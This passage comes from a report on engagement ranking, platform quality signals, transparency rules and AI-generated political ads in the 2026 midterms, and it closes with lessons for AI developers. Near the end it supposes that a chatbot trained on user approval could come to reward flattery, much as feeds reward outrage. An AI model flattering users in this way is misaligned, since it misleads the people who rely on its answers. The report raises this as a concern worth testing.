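If that is right, changing the feed would help less than Allen expects, because the fringe would search for the content it wanted and everyone else would keep ignoring that content. Allen's best reply is his earlier finding that most people who saw the troll farms' posts did not follow their pages, and so had not gone looking for them. But that finding does not show that people believed the posts.

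Demand and ranking are also hard to separate, because an engagement model partly measures demand. One would expect low average exposure and a heavily exposed fringe whether people seek this material out or a feed keeps showing it to those who once lingered on it.

One way to tell them apart is to change people's feeds and measure whether their attitudes change. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this in the Facebook and Instagram experiment mentioned earlier, around the 2020 US election. They gave some users a chronological feed while others kept the ranked feed, and found little difference in political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) replied that Facebook's break-glass measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed during part of the experiment, so the chronological feed was not being compared with Facebook's usual ranking for that period.

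The reply weakens one of the best pieces of evidence against Allen and supports his and Motyl's claim that the measures changed what people saw. It does not show that ordinary ranking changes anyone's politics, only that the experiment may have missed such an effect.

Another possible reason why 2024 was calm is that people using AI in campaigns held back to limit their legal and reputational risks. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which questions whether cost, quality and distribution are what limit deepfakes, found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, for this reason. The consultant behind the Biden robocall, for example, faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. This restraint could weaken if penalties became rare or voters stopped minding.

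### The 2026 midterms

The low numbers from 2024 reflect the models and habits of that year. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of a catastrophe "should not be mistaken for stability", and paid advertising has changed enormously since then.

Campaigns spent about $50,000 on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports at least 164 ads by early September 2026, most of them pro-Republican. In October the project's count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, which it called "almost certainly" too low. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the vote and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated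 groups. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), so AI ads made up less than 3% of it.

Some of these ads used AI only to enhance ordinary footage, while others showed invented scenes, including one of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

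The October totals come to more than $600,000 per ad, far more than it costs to generate a video. This fits Motyl and Gurley's point that reach is the scarce resource. But these campaigns bought their reach, so a platform could rank ordinary posts exactly as Allen would like and still show voters a deceptive ad.

The ads may not have worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas. Republicans, whose side placed most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses. But election results alone cannot show whether the ads worked, because Talarico's margin and the Republicans' losses might both have been larger without the deepfakes and AI ads.

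Voters have also begun to get election information directly from AI. Only 8% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, according to a survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). But about 40% of voters in a survey described by Xinhua had received election details through an AI search summary, which people often see without asking for it. Researchers found that chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Allen's account of engagement ranking does not cover wrong chatbot answers, because they reach voters without anyone liking or sharing them.

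Safeguards against fakes remain weak. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material.

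Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI said it had stopped in October. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets were publishing them. This complicates the view that making a fake matters much less than distributing it, because here the quality of the writing helped get the stories published.

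## What Allen asks of platforms and AI developers

Allen wants platforms to rank content mainly by its quality, and he wants governments to make them publish enough data for outsiders to see what their ranking does. He worked out both ideas for social media and search. He has said much less about AI developers, so most of the lessons for them come from his colleagues or from inference.

### Instagram search and Google search

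In January 2024, Instagram began blocking searches for some terms related to eating disorders and self-injury. Allen once worked on removing harmful posts from Instagram's recommendations and calls his time there a "personal failure". In February, he welcomed the block in *Why Is Instagram Search More Harmful Than Google Search?* but took it as an admission that the company could not build a safe search engine.

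Instagram had blocked "bulimic" but not "bulimia", so Allen searched for the second word. Three of the first 15 results broke the National Eating Disorders Association's guidelines on what is safe to share. Google's top results for the same word came from medical organisations such as the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. When he limited the Google search to Instagram, the results again came mostly from hospitals and health charities. One query is a small test of how often Instagram fails, but it shows that good posts were there and that Instagram's search had passed over them.

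Roughly speaking, Google scores results for quality and relevance. Since 2015 it has published its definition of quality in guidelines for the people it pays to rate results. Raters consider who is responsible for a page and how much effort, originality and skill went into it. Google predicts quality from many signals, the oldest of which is PageRank. PageRank divides each page's score among the pages it links to, so a link from a respected site counts for more. If a hospital's page has a score of 8 and links to four pages, it passes 2 to each (leaving out a correction factor). An obscure blog with a score of 0.1 can pass on only 0.1 in total, however many pages it links to.

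Allen calculated PageRank for 20 million Instagram accounts, using a public archive of web pages. Most of the accounts Google had found on Instagram scored fairly well, and some had among the highest scores on the platform. Almost none of the accounts in Instagram's own results had a measurable score, and none of the three that had posted harmful material did. The one account in Instagram's results that scored high belonged to an influencer. Allen offers this as evidence that PageRank would not drive out independent creators, though a single account is weak evidence for that.

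Relevance matters too. Google places bulimia within a hierarchy of topics, so if it runs out of good results on bulimia, it can show good results on eating disorders in general. Instagram's search seemed to handle topics poorly, so once it had shown the safe posts containing the word, it had only unsafe ones left.

### Why demoting bad posts is not enough

Instagram tries to push harmful posts down. Allen guesses that its formula is something like the probability of engagement minus ten times the probability that the post breaks a rule. He thinks this fails because people who promote eating disorders keep changing their words and images, while a classifier learns only from harms the company has already found and labelled. The company also needs a classifier that works in every language. Eleven of his 15 results were in Spanish, although he had set the app to English. He suspected that the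 Spanish filter was weaker but allowed that there could be a harmless reason.

Subtracting points for violations also doesn't lower the score of a post that is worthless but breaks no rules. The invented scores below compare a copied video with an original one, neither of which is likely to break a rule.

| | Predicted engagement | Chance of a violation | Quality | Engagement − 10 × violation | Engagement + 0.5 × quality |
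|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied video | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Original video | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The demotion formula ranks the copy higher, but giving quality a weight above about 0.29 reverses the order.

Allen would define Instagram's best content as posts from people who know and care about their subject and want to help their audience. The worst would come from accounts that gather an audience "to make a quick buck", which fits the troll farms and slop pages. He would have people rate a collection of posts, then train models to predict the ratings, and track whether Instagram's results were as safe as Google's for the same query. He also wants larger safety teams that include experts on each subject.

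Allen admits that Google is an imperfect standard for comparison. Its image search returned inappropriate pictures, often without the responsible articles they came from. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* is much more critical, describing Google's results in 2025 as dominated by low-quality and often AI-generated content, affiliate spam and advertisements.

### Can AI fake effort and originality?

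AI makes several signs of quality easier to fake. A check for duplicated text will miss a newly generated article, just as Meta's rules on copied posts miss new AI images. Length, polish and a full author biography used to take some effort and now take almost none. A named author is also weak evidence of quality, since the Iranian operation invented seven journalists.

Signals that depend on other people, such as links from established sites, should hold up better, though people have long manipulated them. Allen told Dean Jackson of Tech Policy Press, in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (2025), that Google's founders foresaw this manipulation in the 1990s. Bloggers later linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became Google's top result for the phrase. A spammer can now generate the linking sites as well. Relying more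 on reputation also disadvantages honest newcomers, who start with no links.

### Does quality pay?

Allen was one of ten contributors to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed public account of how platforms use signals other than engagement. The paper draws on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven platforms, three universities and one institute. They discussed 20 propositions, and the paper sets out the public evidence for each, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

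The paper gives figures for how much more people use ranked feeds than chronological ones. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. They also raised the share of Facebook views going to untrustworthy sources by 70%, because the ranked feed had included some measures of quality. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures are a good argument against abolishing ranking, though Allen does not propose that.

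Adding quality to the ranking can increase usage, but slowly. Facebook removed many quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users, and after a month their activity was up by around 0.4% on some measures. After two years it was lower than other users'. YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, but by three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Ravi Iyer, another contributor and former Meta employee, said in Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years.

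In the Facebook test, the quality terms against clickbait and ad farms mattered most, so the business case is strongest for demoting slop and similar content.

Platforms can also ask users about individual posts and train a model to predict the answers. Facebook tried this for political posts by asking whether a post was worth the user's time, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence that such surveys improve retention. They still consider surveys and better quality measures the most promising near-term steps. Some participants thought generative AI could rate quality more cheaply than people, but that discussion was speculative.

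The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report with Allen among its 16 contributors, bases policy proposals on some of these lessons. It argues that platforms have options besides today's feeds and chronological ones. Platforms would have to disclose the data and weights they use in ranking and the measures they use to judge the teams that design it. Users could choose between ranking systems, at least one of them designed for their long-term benefit, and minors would get such a system by default. Platforms would also have to run experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months; the YouTube loss at three weeks shows why the experiments need to be long. They would have to publish the overall results and submit them to an independent audit.

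### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Researchers no longer need a company's permission to test some of these ideas. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. A language model scored the political posts in their feeds for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes further down one group's feeds and added more such posts to another group's.

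After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The margins of error for both changes only just exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. In the 2024 version of the paper, they found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

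Another result fits Allen's argument poorly. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which is not what Zuckerberg's curve would predict. However, the comparison was exploratory and covered only posts that X had already selected for people's feeds. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such selection can hide the underlying relationship between quality and engagement.

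A larger experiment ran for six months around the same election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives, hostility between parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, equivalent to narrowing the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

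The alternative closest to Allen's approach added stories from 95 credible news sources of varied politics. It reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. But participants showed no overall improvement in their knowledge of the news and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

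These results suggest that a company can change what its feed favours at little cost, and that the political benefit to each user is small. Like the 2020 experiment, these trials did not change content farms' incentives. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because creators would adapt, but nobody has shown this yet.

### Who decides what counts as quality?

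Any quality score requires somebody to judge what people say, and in the United States that work has become a political target. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes hearings in which the Republican congressman Jim Jordan attacked social media companies for dealing with the Biden administration over content removals. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything", partly because of concerns about censorship. Leaving posts up answers a complaint about deletion, but a post near the bottom of a long feed still loses most of its audience.

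The objection is strong for politics. One of the eight attitudes in the X experiment was opposition to bipartisan cooperation, which a voter can hold for respectable reasons. Immigration and abortion also have no source equivalent to the Mayo Clinic, which Allen uses in his own, much easier example. He expects any reasonable person to prefer the clinic's post about bulimia to one from a random account, even if the random account has more likes.

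Allen thinks platforms needn't be "scared" of assessing quality, and Iyer says that ranking political posts by engagement is also a choice. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more neutral signal, which is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. Suppose one post gets 950 likes from one party's supporters and 50 from the other's, while a second gets 300 from each. If the platform counts only the likes from the less enthusiastic side, the second post wins by 300 to 50. The platform doesn't have to decide who is right, but an accurate report that embarrasses one party could rank low.

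Allen also sees safety staff as protection against government censorship. He told Jackson that Turkey's president had threatened to shut off platforms that did not remove his political opponents, and that X complied. The company had already laid off the people who might have negotiated something better.

### Counting exposures

Allen does not want governments to write platforms' ranking formulas. Motyl, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency*, report that 77% of the Integrity Institute's experts ranked transparency about the scale and cause of harm as the most important policy step. The experts preferred it to compulsory design rules because the safest design varies from platform to platform. A chronological feed, for example, is only sometimes safer.

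The theory is that publishing the right numbers changes what is good for the company, which gives its safety staff more influence. Allen (2022), in *Sculpting the Future of Social Media through Incentives and Regulation*, uses the example of Instagram Kids, a planned version of the app for children. News of the plan came out in spring 2021. On 14 September the press reported internal research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls, and on 27 September the company paused the project. The timing fits his theory, though the disclosure was a leak, with all the scandal that brings, and a routine annual report might have much less effect. Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Case for Transparency* (2025) also links outside research on platforms to changes in their policies and to lawsuits over discrimination. (The institute made Allen a fellow in 2023.)

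Companies prefer to publish prevalence, the share of views that are of harmful content. The percentages sound reassuring, but on a platform with 10 billion views a day, a prevalence of 0.05% means people see harmful content 5 million times a day. Prevalence also doesn't show how concentrated the exposure is among users, as with Instagram's self-harm figure. Removal figures are no better, because they don't show how many people saw the content. Meta said it removed 49.2 million Facebook posts for child sexual exploitation in 2023, but, as Motyl and colleagues point out, anywhere from almost nobody to billions of people might have seen them.

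In his slides for *Meaningful Platform Transparency* (Allen, 2023), he lists what he wants companies to publish instead.

| Subject | What Allen wants disclosed |
|---|---|
| Scale | total exposures and number of people exposed, by type of harm, region and age |
| Cause | the share of exposures that came from algorithmic feeds, from accounts users follow and from repeat offenders |
| Concentration | how many times each exposed user saw harmful content |
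| Evidence for outsiders | at least 10,000 of the most viewed public posts, and a random sample of at least 10,000 public views, every day or week |
| Company decisions | the main terms in the ranking, the measures used in product tests, and staffing of safety teams |

He also wants companies to publish the real curve of harmful content against predicted engagement, which would test his central claim directly.

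### What the law can add

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some of this. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and children. They must then take steps to reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

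In 2022, before the law was final, Allen judged it "not quite there yet" on the kind of data that had changed Instagram's mind. But he liked that regulators could expand the audits and risk assessments over time, because platforms change faster than legislation.

Critics doubt that this kind of law makes companies safer. In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, Citron and Waldman (2026) argue that paperwork has replaced real collaboration on safety. In a discussion with Jackson and Allen, Waldman explained that a legal duty passes from lawyers to product managers to engineers, and each group reinterprets it. Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* questions whether anyone can still push these companies to invest in safety.

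Allen replied that 84% of the Institute's members wanted more regulation of social media, and that many laid-off safety workers now work for regulators and civil society groups. This shows that people in the field welcome regulation, but it doesn't show that regulation works, and Allen added that the type of policy "really, really matters". He also said that, as far as he could tell, Meta's layoffs had hit its user researchers, who asked users about their bad experiences, especially hard. Disclosure rules may not solve this problem, because a company can't publish data it has stopped collecting.

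### Lessons for AI developers

Allen gives little direct advice on AI. According to the introduction to the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's *Can AI break the engagement trap?*, an August 2025 interview, he holds that regulatory pressure and transparency "still matter most". In the discussion with Jackson that November, he spoke about platforms, not generative AI.

The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* compares the rise of AI with that of social media and argues that many obstacles to making AI safe are ones integrity workers have faced for years. According to the Institute's *Research* page, its members responded in October 2025 to a European Commission consultation on the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

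In 2023, four members, Mehta, Amos and colleagues, made more specific suggestions in *Why AI May Make Integrity Jobs Harder*. They criticised "post-hoc safety", in which a company releases a product and lets its users discover the dangers. They wanted integrity workers involved earlier in development, and they wanted AI companies to share information about threats and stop leaving moderation to low-paid workers in poorer countries. Some integrity workers have since moved into AI. Magid (2026) reports in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* that many of the nearly 1,400 attendees at a trust and safety conference in July 2026 were working on making AI platforms safer.

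Allen's platform work suggests some further steps, though these are inferences, not his own proposals. A developer that trains a chatbot on users' approval, or judges it by how often they return, could end up rewarding flattery much as feeds reward outrage. It could run year-long experiments to test whether this happens. It could also publish counts instead of rates. If 0.01% of a billion daily conversations went badly wrong, that would be 100,000 a day, and the public would need to know whether those conversations involved 100,000 people or a few thousand who came back repeatedly.

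The comparison has limits, which Iyer and others debated in a discussion of social media and AI companions (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025)). A feed selects from other people's posts, so changing it changes what those people make. A chatbot writes its own answer, so its developer has more direct control and no creators to influence. A chatbot that searches the web is an exception, because it has to choose sources and so needs quality signals as much as Google does.

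Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to check than social platforms, which can release samples of public posts, because chatbot conversations are private and often intimate. Allen's 2022 slides listed private chat among the growing parts of social media and left open how large a private space should be allowed to get. To check chatbots, outsiders would probably have to rely on independent auditors with access to a company's records, or on regular surveys of users like those researchers already run for social media.
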